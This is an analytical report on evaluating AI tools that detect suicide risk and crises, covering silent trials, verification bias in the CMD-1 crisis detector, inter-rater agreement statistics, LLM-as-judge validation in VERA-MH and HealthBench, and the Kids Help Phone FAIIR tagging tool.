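Critics of these waivers worry more about secrecy. In Harvard Medical School's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, researchers object that patients often can't tell when AI is in use and may become "unwitting participants" in a trial. They think investigators should at least tell patients. Their argument is about trials that may affect clinical decisions, so it applies less strongly when the output stays hidden. But a suicide-risk score is sensitive even if no doctor reads it, because it's new information about a person that someone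 could leak or misuse. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, asks whether a hospital that routinely screens records for suicide risk must tell its patients, and the same question applies to silent screening.

A public notice with a way to opt out would address much of this concern with little harm to the research. In the Toronto survey, 68% of families supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others said they didn't know enough about it, which a notice could partly fix.

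### Whether researchers may leave a suicide-risk flag unread

Suppose a tool running silently at a crisis line gives one texter a very high risk score, but the crisis responder notices nothing wrong and ends the conversation. Under the usual design, nobody learns of the score until the trial is over.

One argument for leaving the flag unread is that the texter gets the same care as if there were no trial. Nobody yet knows whether the score predicts risk, which is why Walsh and colleagues kept their model's alerts switched off. About one in 271 of the patients it ranked as highest risk had a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days, so most warnings would have been about people who didn't attempt suicide. Acting on the flags would also change some of the outcomes the tool is meant to predict.

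Several groups of ethicists and clinicians think that researchers who collect signs of suicide risk must act on them. In *New Article Explores Ethical Obligation to Monitor Signals* (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, 2021), ethicists describe an obligation to monitor these signs and plan the response in advance. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (2020), Nock, Kleiman and colleagues surveyed experts about studies that track suicidal thoughts through phones and wearable devices. About 89% said that researchers should review the data at least every weekday, and 94% said that they should respond to a sign of imminent risk within 24 hours. On this view, researchers who choose not to look at flags have a poor excuse for missing one.

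Even in those studies, researchers disagree about whether to respond in real time. In *SIMON*, a project that tracks suicidal thoughts through a mobile app, the researchers decided against it, partly because experts don't agree on how to determine someone's current risk. They gave participants details of local helplines instead. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* adds that contacting people every time they report self-harm would defeat the purpose of the study and might discourage them from reporting it. But contact may be appropriate when someone reports strong suicidal intent.

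The comparison with silent trials is imperfect, because the panel was thinking of volunteers who had agreed to take part, given their contact details and reported their own suicidal thoughts. Vanderbilt's patients had done none of this. Their scores came from facts such as age, diagnoses, medication and past hospital visits, and a weak statistical signal of that kind creates a weaker duty to act than a direct statement does. A crisis-line tool, however, may flag a message in which someone wrote that they had taken pills. If the responder missed that message, the case for reading the flag is about as strong as in a phone study, and the model's accuracy hardly matters because anyone can check the message itself.

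### Delayed review and other safeguards

Researchers can hide the output from front-line staff but let a clinician outside the research team see it. In delayed review, the clinician checks the highest scores on a fixed schedule, after staff have had time to act as usual, and steps in only if someone seems to be in danger and nobody has acted. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a study of young people, researchers reviewed answers three times a day and contacted anyone with a high-risk answer within 15 minutes. A silent trial could use a similar schedule but allow more time before anyone responds.

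The workload depends on the cut-off. Vanderbilt's highest-risk group contained about 33 predictions a day. Reviewing them all would have found a patient who later had a recorded suicide attempt about once every eight days, and one who came back with suicidal thoughts about ten times a week. One clinician might manage 33 charts a day, but it would take up most of their working time, and they couldn't tell from the charts which patients would go on to attempt suicide or return with suicidal thoughts.

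In *Responding to signals of mental and behavioral health risk*, Ali, Morain and colleagues (2022) discuss how to prepare for these signals in trials run within ordinary care. According to a summary by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2022), they advise researchers to define what triggers action, the threshold for it and who is responsible, and to fit the response into existing clinical services. Morain (2026) proposes that health systems should help plan for these signals, but accepts that many may lack the resources.

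The response itself can do harm. Nock and colleagues' panel split evenly on whether to ask emergency services to check on someone at high risk, and some members pointed out that encounters with police are more likely to turn violent for people from racial and ethnic minorities. A phone call from a clinician who knows the patient is usually a better first step.

Delayed review makes the results somewhat less accurate, because a clinician who steps in may prevent the outcome that would have proved the tool right. If the team logs every intervention, it can calculate the results with and without those cases and compare them. There should be few such cases if the cut-off is high, and a slightly less accurate estimate is worth accepting so that a message about an overdose isn't ignored.

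### How staff would respond

A silent trial can't show what staff will do once they see the output. Vanderbilt University's *Risk model guided clinical decision support for suicide screening* (2025) reports a later randomised trial in which the suicide-risk model prompted clinicians with either an alert that interrupted their work or one that didn't. Clinicians were more likely to assess a patient's suicide risk when the alert interrupted them. Years of silent running couldn't have predicted that difference, because it came from how the alert was displayed and not from the accuracy of the score.

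## Judgements collected in live use: a crisis-message detector

Once staff can see a tool's output, they can label it with little extra work, because they already have to look at each flag and can press a button to record whether they thought it was right. The telehealth company Cerebral tested its crisis detector this way, and the detector scored far better on live messages than on old ones. The way the company collected the labels may explain some of that improvement.

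### Two tests of CMD-1

Cerebral provides online mental health care in the US, and its patients can message their clinicians through an app. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Crisis Message Detector-1 (CMD-1), which looks for messages that a crisis specialist should see. These include signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury and domestic violence. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also count as crises.

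CMD-1 has two stages. A filter first keeps only messages that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness" or "feel terrible". A logistic regression model then uses the words and short phrases in each remaining message to estimate the probability that it is a crisis. To set the cut-off, the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20. The resulting cut-off was a probability of 0.01.

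Crises are rare, which made it hard to build a test set. Labellers found only 17 crises among 596 randomly chosen messages that had passed the filter. The team therefore used a log of patients who had reported a crisis and labelled 606 messages that those patients had sent in the week before, of which 365 were crises. The team pooled the two groups and randomly assigned 721 messages to the training set and 481 to the retrospective test set.

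Before launch, they retrained the model on all 1,202 messages. CMD-1 then ran live throughout October 2022.

| | Past messages | Live messages |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | about a third | about 0.5% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97% |
| Specificity, among messages that passed the filter | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

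At this cut-off, CMD-1 flagged 88% of the non-crises among past messages, so a flag hardly raised the chance that a message was a crisis. Only about 5% of the live messages that passed the filter were crises. At that base rate, its positive predictive value should have dropped to about 6%, but it almost doubled.

### Why the live score was higher

Swaminathan and colleagues think the past non-crisis messages were unusually hard to recognise, because many came from patients who were days away from a crisis. One such patient wrote, "I used to want things, now I don't want anything", which is harder for a model to rule out as a crisis than a thank-you note.

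This is probably part of the explanation, but only 241 of the 820 past non-crises (29%) came from the week before a crisis. The other 579 came from the random sample. AUC is an average over all pairs of a crisis and a non-crisis, so it's possible to work out how hard those 29% would have to be. Suppose CMD-1 ranked the other 71% as well as it ranked live messages:

0.82 ≈ 0.71 × 0.98 + 0.29 × 0.44

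An AUC of 0.44 is worse than guessing, and would mean the model scored these non-crises higher, on average, than real crises. That is possible, but something else probably changed too. The filter doesn't explain the difference, because every past message had also passed it, and the model's live AUC on messages that passed was slightly higher, at 0.99. Retraining on two-thirds more messages may have helped, and the past crises may have been harder to recognise. The live labels may also have favoured the tool.

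The team tested their explanation by randomly removing non-crisis messages from the live set until crises were as common as in the past set. Over 100 repetitions, the median AUC was 0.82, the same as in the past set. They concluded that CMD-1 had performed about equally well in both tests, and that the difference in results came largely from the proportion and type of non-crisis messages.

But removing non-crises at random shouldn't change the AUC, because a random subset has the same mix of scores as the full set. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, confirmed this in simulations where positives made up 1% to 50% of the data. The AUC should therefore have stayed near 0.98. Swaminathan and colleagues describe the removed messages as "true negatives", which may explain the drop. If they removed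 only messages that CMD-1 had correctly left unflagged, false alarms would have risen from about 0.3% of the non-crises to more than a fifth. That would lower the AUC whether or not the past messages were harder, so the match at 0.82 is weak evidence for their explanation.

The reported median score for non-crisis messages was 0.079 in the past set and 0.019 in the live one. The live median is hard to reconcile with the reported specificity. With a cut-off of 0.01, a median of 0.019 means that CMD-1 would have flagged more than half of the non-crisis messages it scored, but the specificity implies that it flagged 3%. Either the median is wrong or the live cut-off was higher than 0.01. A higher cut-off would explain some of the rise in specificity, but not the rise in AUC.

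### How the live messages got their labels

Every ten minutes, CMD-1 posted newly flagged messages to the crisis team's Slack channel. Each post contained the message, a link to the patient's record and two buttons labelled "appropriately flagged" and "inappropriately flagged". A specialist read the message and pressed one of the buttons, typically within about a minute. The researchers used these button presses as the reference standard for flagged messages.

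Each review was open and done by one person in a hurry, so it was exposed to automation bias. The specialists rejected about a third of the flags, so they weren't approving everything, but they were answering a lenient question. A specialist could reasonably call a flag on "I'm so depressed" appropriate without thinking the patient was in danger. The 66% is best read as the share of flags that specialists considered worth raising.

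Three people trained by crisis specialists labelled the past messages, and specialists settled the cases where the three disagreed or were unsure. Because the live messages were labelled differently, the difference between 0.82 and 0.98 could come from the labelling as well as from the messages.

The researchers relied on Cerebral's usual procedures to identify crises among the roughly 101,700 live messages that CMD-1 did not flag. Company policy required support staff who came across a missed crisis to pass it to the specialists, who recorded it in a spreadsheet. The failure analysis covers 17 missed crises. Every other unflagged message counted as a non-crisis.

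Swaminathan and colleagues expected this to work well because the policy covered all crisis messages. It's better than no check, but a policy can't show how often busy staff notice a crisis and report it. Staff who know that a detector is running might also read less carefully.

### What unnoticed crises would do to the results

*Partial verification* means checking the true status of only some cases, typically those the tool flagged. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes it from differential verification, where the remaining cases get a different and usually weaker check. CMD-1's evaluation falls between the two, since a specialist judged each flagged message but the evaluation relied on someone reporting a problem for the rest.

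One example from de Groot and colleagues is a test that rules out a broken elbow if the patient can straighten the arm. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray, and those who passed got a phone call a week or so later. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed. Cerebral's follow-up was weaker than these phone calls because it waited for reports. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

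For CMD-1, the main risk is to the sensitivity estimate. The reported percentages imply that it detected about 516 crises, so with 17 known misses its sensitivity was 516 / 533, or 97%. The table below recalculates sensitivity assuming there were also crises that nobody noticed.

| Unnoticed crises | Share of unflagged messages | Sensitivity | Unflagged messages that were truly non-crises |
|---|---|---|---|
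| 0 | 0% | 97% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 82% | 99.88% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 50% | 99.49% |

One overlooked crisis in every thousand unflagged messages would cut sensitivity to 82%. The last column barely changes, so a company could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of unflagged messages were safe even if its tool missed half of all crises. Positive predictive value doesn't change, because it depends only on flagged messages.

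Even the number of known misses is uncertain. The failure analysis lists four crisis messages that the keyword filter screened out because they used phrases, such as "tired of being alive", that weren't on its list. The paper's table of message characteristics gives 28. The filter's reported sensitivity of 99.3% is consistent with four. If 28 is correct, CMD-1 missed 41 known crisis messages and its sensitivity was about 93%, not counting any misses that nobody noticed.

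### Reviewing a sample of unflagged messages

The remedy is to draw unflagged messages at random, have specialists judge them, and scale up the result. The specialists should also get some flagged messages in the same batch, without knowing which are which. The standard calculation is the Begg–Greenes correction, named after the two researchers who proposed it:

corrected sensitivity = (N₁ × p₁) / (N₁ × p₁ + N₂ × p₂)

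N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of true cases among those checked in each group. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of cancer screening. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 people. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find 5. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

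The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who were checked are as likely to be true cases as those who weren't. A random sample meets this condition by design, but Cerebral's 17 known misses don't, because staff reported them for looking like crises.

But a small sample isn't enough. Cronin and Vickers point out that when checks find very few missed cases, each one has a large effect on the estimate. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. The problem would be worse for CMD-1. In a sample of 1,000 unflagged messages, finding two crises would put sensitivity at 72%, one would put it at 84%, and none would put it at 100%. Even if the sample contained none, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 63%. This follows from the rule of three, which says that if n random cases contain no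 misses, the true rate of misses among such cases could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

Cerebral could estimate missed crises more precisely, for the same effort, by sampling unevenly. Crises are probably more common among the 9,000 or so messages that passed the filter but got a low score than among the 92,676 that the filter stopped. Suppose specialists read one in three of the first group and one in 50 of the second. Each crisis they found would then count as three or 50, depending on the group. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares several methods that use this kind of weighting. At ten seconds each, the specialists could read the sample of about 4,900 mostly short messages in about two working days, which seems little work for an estimate of how many crises the detector misses.

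*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the lead authors' employer. A language model searched 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed those that it flagged but the app's own safety classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, compared with 456 conversations that it had flagged. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught 85% of the known cases, and any false alarms among them would lower that figure. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

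That search couldn't find cases that both systems had missed, so clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing either system's output. Six contained suicide risk or self-harm. The language model had flagged all six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in each. This is a much better design than Cerebral's, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the language model's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the app fails to respond to such a risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Only 1% of the sampled conversations contained a risk, so the app could still be failing in about half of the conversations that contain one.

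In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested Sona, a chatbot that alerts clinicians when a questionnaire answer or a conversation suggests suicidal thoughts. Its conversation classifier caught all 58 suicidal dialogues in an outside test set. In live use, clinicians looked for missed cases only among participants who had already reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire or triggered an alert. The clinicians found none, but Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't estimate how many disclosures the classifier missed.

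### The fall in response times

Before Cerebral introduced CMD-1, responses to chat messages took more than nine hours on average, according to the company's internal analysis. With CMD-1, the daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes the change as a drop from 10 hours to under 10 minutes.

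This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so other changes at the company could have contributed. It also compares an average with a median, and a few messages left overnight or over a weekend can raise an average a lot. The earlier figure is for chat messages in general, while the later one covers only messages that CMD-1 flagged, so a crisis it missed could still have waited for hours. Even so, the drop is very large and the mechanism is obvious, since CMD-1 flagged urgent messages and got them to specialists within minutes. It very likely made triage faster, though the study can't show how much faster.

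The timing also ended when a specialist pressed the button, which may have been well before anyone spoke to the patient. In the Sona study, clinicians first tried to contact people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, but over the following month they reached only 73 of the 172 participants who had triggered one.

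## How agreement is measured, and comparing a tool with a panel of clinicians

Cerebral had one specialist judge each flag, so its results can't show whether a second specialist would have agreed. When several clinicians judge the same cases, researchers can measure how often the clinicians agree with one another and use that as a benchmark for the tool. The result depends heavily on which statistic the researchers use and whether they score the tool and the clinicians against the same standard.

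### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two crisis responders read the same 1,000 messages. Each flags 50 as suicidal, but only 20 messages are flagged by both.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A does not flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

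The two raters agree on 940 of 1,000 messages, or 94%, but nearly all of that agreement comes from messages that neither of them flagged. When one rater flags a message, the other also flags it only 40% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flagged 5% of messages at random would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them and both leave 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% unflagged, so they would agree on 90.5%. With an observed agreement of 94%, kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

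*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, write it as:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels)

Here that is 1 − 0.06 / 0.095, again about 0.37. The two statistics nearly always match when two raters use each label equally often. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count "low" versus "moderate" risk as a smaller disagreement than "low" versus "imminent".

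### Why kappa falls when a category is rare

If the two responders had each flagged 500 messages and still disagreed on 60, percent agreement would again be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88. The same 60 disagreements would lower kappa less because chance agreement would be only 50%, which leaves much more room for agreement above chance.

Kappa can also fall without any change in the raters' skill. Suppose both responders catch 80% of true crises, wrongly flag 5% of other messages, and make their mistakes independently.

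| | 50% of messages are crises | 2% of messages are crises |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 79% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Chance that B flags a message that A flagged | 76% | 23% |

Critics object that kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree, and that kappas from services with different base rates aren't comparable. Some propose correcting for chance differently. Kilem Gwet's AC1 assumes little chance agreement when a category is rare, while prevalence-adjusted kappa always sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question. For the first example, AC1 is 0.93 and prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.88.

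For a crisis line, these alternatives seem too generous, because they give a high score to two responders who share only 20 of their 50 flags. The last row of the table suggests the fall in kappa is partly real. When crises are rare, most flags are false alarms, and one responder's flag is a poor guide to whether the other will also flag. A simpler proposal is to report agreement on positives and negatives separately, so readers can see which is low.

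### Scoring many tags at once

Percent agreement is even more misleading when a conversation can have several tags. The original Kids Help Phone list had 19. If two of them apply, a tool that assigns no tags is right on the other 17, or 89%. A tool that finds one of the two and adds a wrong one also scores 89%, though it is clearly more useful. On the expanded list of 39 tags, the tool that assigns none would score 95%.

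F1 avoids this because it ignores tags that nobody assigned. The first tool gets an F1 of 0 and the second gets 0.5. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), a study of an Indian crisis helpline, used kappa for questions with one answer and F1 for questions where raters could select several.

Someone still has to decide what counts as correct when reviewers choose different tags. Suppose all three reviewers choose "anxiety", two add "family" and one adds "school". Tool A assigns all three tags, and tool B assigns only "anxiety".

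| A tag is correct if | Correct tags | F1 of tool A | F1 of tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| any reviewer chose it | anxiety, family, school | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| at least two reviewers chose it | anxiety, family | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| all reviewers chose it | anxiety | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Either tool can score higher, depending on the rule. The "any reviewer" rule favours tools that assign many tags, while the "all reviewers" rule favours tools that assign few. Adding reviewers strengthens both effects, because a larger panel will choose more tags in total but have fewer that every member agrees on.

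### Positive and negative percent agreement

In this field, people often call any comparison answer a reference standard. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term for the best available method of establishing whether someone has the condition, and requires that the method ignore the new test's result. If a study's comparator falls short of this, the US regulator advises against the words "sensitivity" and "specificity", because they imply that the comparator is right. The calculations stay the same, but the names change:

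positive percent agreement = cases both call positive / cases the comparator calls positive

negative percent agreement = cases both call negative / cases the comparator calls negative

Under this guidance, the SafeUT network had a positive percent agreement of 62% with the counsellors' ratings, and its sensitivity to suicide risk is unknown. The guidance is nonbinding and covers diagnostic devices, so a helpline doesn't have to follow it, but the reasoning applies to any tool scored against labels that may be wrong.

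The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone. In its example, two tests each agree with the comparator on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. Positive percent agreement is 67.8% for one and 97.6% for the other. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

overall agreement = P × positive percent agreement + (1 − P) × negative percent agreement

P is the share of cases that the comparator classifies as positive. When P is small, the tool's performance on positives hardly affects overall agreement. Biswas, also at the FDA, criticises the same habits in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*.

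A study of crisis detection shows how much kappa can obscure. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared three language models with a psychologist from their company on 173 chatbot messages. The psychologist saw a crisis in 12 of them. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Kappa | Crises found | Positive percent agreement | Negative percent agreement |
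|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.67 | 9 of 12 | 75% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 9 of 12 | 75% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 91% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest kappa but found the most crises. Its kappa is low because it raised 15 flags that the psychologist didn't, which may be acceptable in a tool meant to catch emergencies. Finding one extra crisis out of 12 could easily be luck, but kappa would have ranked the models the same way if the difference were real. This matters because researchers use kappa to choose models. For *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested three models on 206 messages, picked the one with the highest kappa against human experts, and used it to label another 2,046.

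The comparator can be wrong even when agreement is reported carefully. In another FDA example, a new test and its comparator agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. A new test that is better than its comparator will also disagree with it often, and no statistic can distinguish it from a bad test. Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. When the example includes four times as many people without the condition, positive percent agreement drops from 91% to 77%, although neither test has changed. This happens because more of the comparator's positives are false alarms, and the new test correctly rejects most of those.

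### The VERA-MH study

VERA-MH is an open-source benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. One language model plays the user, the chatbot replies, and another model, the judge, scores the conversation with a rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether clinicians would give the same scores. All the authors work for and hold equity in Spring Health, which developed the benchmark.

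They simulated 90 chats. Three models each played ten user profiles in conversations with three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six Spring Health clinicians, two of them psychologists and the rest counsellors or family therapists, rated the chats without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Three clinicians rated each chat on five points:

- whether the chatbot noticed possible risk
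- whether it asked about that risk
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it respected the limits of AI

They rated each point as "best practice", as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm, or as having "high potential for harm". They could also mark a point as not relevant.

This gave 450 items, five for each chat. The three clinicians all agreed on 336, split two to one on 113, and gave three different answers on one. Their alpha was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers then took the majority answer as the panel consensus and compared it with the answers from GPT-4o, the judge model. Alpha between GPT-4o and the consensus was 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87). Three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

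It's tempting to conclude that the judge is more reliable than a clinician. But the 0.77 compares clinicians with one another, while the 0.81 compares the judge with a consensus, which is less noisy because two clinicians can outvote a third who makes a mistake. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently:

- Two clinicians agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).
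- The majority of the three is right 97% of the time.
- A judge that is also right 90% of the time agrees with the majority 88% of the time.
- A judge that is right only 85% of the time agrees with the majority 83% of the time.

So even a judge worse than every clinician can appear to beat them.

Bentley and colleagues also report a fairer figure, an alpha of 0.76 when the judge was added as an extra rater alongside the clinicians, which is almost the same as without it. Two clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, and the judge disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350. On this evidence, the judge agrees with a Spring Health clinician about as well as another Spring Health clinician does, which is still a good result.

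An unfair comparison can also favour the clinicians. Individual clinicians matched the consensus in 1,235 of 1,350 ratings, or 91%, while the judge matched it about 86% of the time, by a rough calculation from its alpha. But each clinician, unlike the judge, had helped to decide the consensus.

Overall agreement also doesn't show how many harmful items a judge misses, which matters for a safety benchmark. Each of the four judges found between 82 and 90 of the 106 items that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm (a positive percent agreement of 77 to 85%). A developer who relied on one of these judges would miss about one in five harmful behaviours.

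The clinicians may have reached a higher alpha than outsiders would, because they worked for the same company, trained on the rubric together and got feedback after every 30 chats. Even so, 63 of their 229 disagreements were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The rubric makes such extreme splits likely, because one harmful behaviour is enough to decide the whole rating. The chats were also artificial, and the clinicians found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic. Each judge's ratings were consistent over five runs, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, but a judge could have made the same mistakes in every run.

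### Comparing a tool and clinicians on equal terms

The fair method is to score the judge and each clinician against the same group of other clinicians. Suppose six clinicians have all rated the same chats. Researchers leave out the first clinician, form a consensus from the other five, and score both the first clinician and the judge against it. They repeat this for each clinician and average the results.

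*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test compares the model with each human rater in turn, allows the model a margin because it is cheaper, and accepts it as a replacement if it wins against at least half of them. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that the method needs at least four raters per case to reduce noise. VERA-MH had three, so leaving one out leaves two, who cannot form a majority when they disagree.

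Panels like VERA-MH's, where different clinicians rate different chats, need a different approach. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly replaces one human rating per case with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel drops by more than a set margin. About 100 cases are often enough. On real data, language models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mostly on the task.

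The choice of comparison can have a large effect on measured agreement. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the correlation between model and human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.52 when the models were compared with the average of three people instead of with each person separately. He et al. reanalysed three studies of models that grade software work, and the best model judge in each scored below a held-out human overall.

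A model can do better than a human rater in a fair comparison. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group discussions, held out each of four raters in turn on 40 statements. The model was closer to the average of the other three raters in 36 cases, the held-out rater was closer in 10, and they tied in 114. But this method rewards typical answers, so a clinician who notices a danger that the rest of the panel missed will score worse than a model that also missed it.

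Reviewing only disputed cases introduces another bias. If researchers select cases because the human raters disagreed, those raters will necessarily agree poorly on them, but a model that played no part in the selection need not. To test this, He and colleagues replaced the model with a held-out human. On disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage over the panel as the model had.

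The Indian helpline study has a problem similar to VERA-MH's. Shah and colleagues report that the model matched or exceeded human agreement on all three single-answer questions. For clients' attitudes to AI, for example, kappa was 0.75 between two research assistants and 0.82 between the model and the human labels. But a further reviewer had corrected some of the labels the model was compared with, while the comparison between assistants used uncorrected labels. The model may be as good as the assistants, but we can't conclude from these figures that it is better.

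### HealthBench and newer studies

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots' answers to health questions. A grader model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets each criterion on a list. To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases. The paper reports that OpenAI found agreement of 55 to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

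This is a more even comparison than 0.81 against 0.77, because 94% of the cases had only two physicians, so no majority could outvote a mistake. It also shows that the human standard can be low. When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so even a grader that matched every unanimous pair would agree with individual physicians only about 89% of the time.

The reanalysis also found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was unclearly worded, compared with 13.4% where the medical question itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This casts doubt on the usual explanation that physicians disagree because medicine is ambiguous. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. Better-written test cases should raise agreement somewhat, but missing information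 explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

HealthBench reports *macro F1*, which averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Physicians judged 77% of criteria met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 as the grader. The score also depends on which physicians a study recruits. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared one judge model with two separate groups of physicians and found a macro F1 of 0.78 with one group and 0.74 with the other.

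Results for newer models are mixed. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best model on one set of cases agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time, but no single off-the-shelf model matched physicians on all five tasks. Claude was the harshest of three commercial models on one task and the most lenient on another, so a hospital can't assume that a judge validated on one kind of case will work on another. The choice of grader can also affect a benchmark's results. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three models grade pairs of HealthBench answers, and all three reached the same verdict on only 38% of the pairs.

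A model can also catch up with clinicians because the clinicians agree less with each other. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how scoring rubrics written by clinicians and by language models ranked the same AI outputs. In the first four experiments, the median rank correlation was 0.47 to 0.57 between clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between clinicians and models. In the last three, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and models. Agreement between clinicians and models rose a little, but much of the reversal came from the fall in agreement between clinicians.

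## Expert review at Kids Help Phone: agreement with the tool and with the original labels

The VERA-MH researchers could compare their model only with the clinicians on the panel, but researchers at Kids Help Phone also had the tags that responders had recorded after each conversation. Expert reviewers agreed with the tool more than with those tags. The comparison covers only 40 conversations, and the team picked many of them because they were complicated or looked badly tagged.

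Kids Help Phone has over 1,500 active volunteer responders and handled more than 273,000 text conversations in 2025, 30% more than the year before (Toronto Metropolitan University, 2026). *FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name, short for Frontline Assistant: Issue Identification and Recommendation, that suggests issue tags for each conversation. The researchers hope it will save responders effort and make the tags more accurate. Most of them worked at Kids Help Phone or the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. They released the study as a preprint in 2024, and the journal npj Digital Medicine published it in 2025.

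### How the team built the tool

The team had 703,975 text conversations from January 2018 to February 2023, involving about 340,000 texters and 7,900 responders. One responder had chosen at least one of 19 tags for each conversation, and usually nobody checked the choice. Most tags name a problem, such as suicide, grief or physical abuse. Others describe the contact, such as "prank" or "did not engage", which is for people who never answer the greeting. The most common tag, anxiety/stress, appeared in more than 244,000 conversations, and the rarest, prank, in 2,800.

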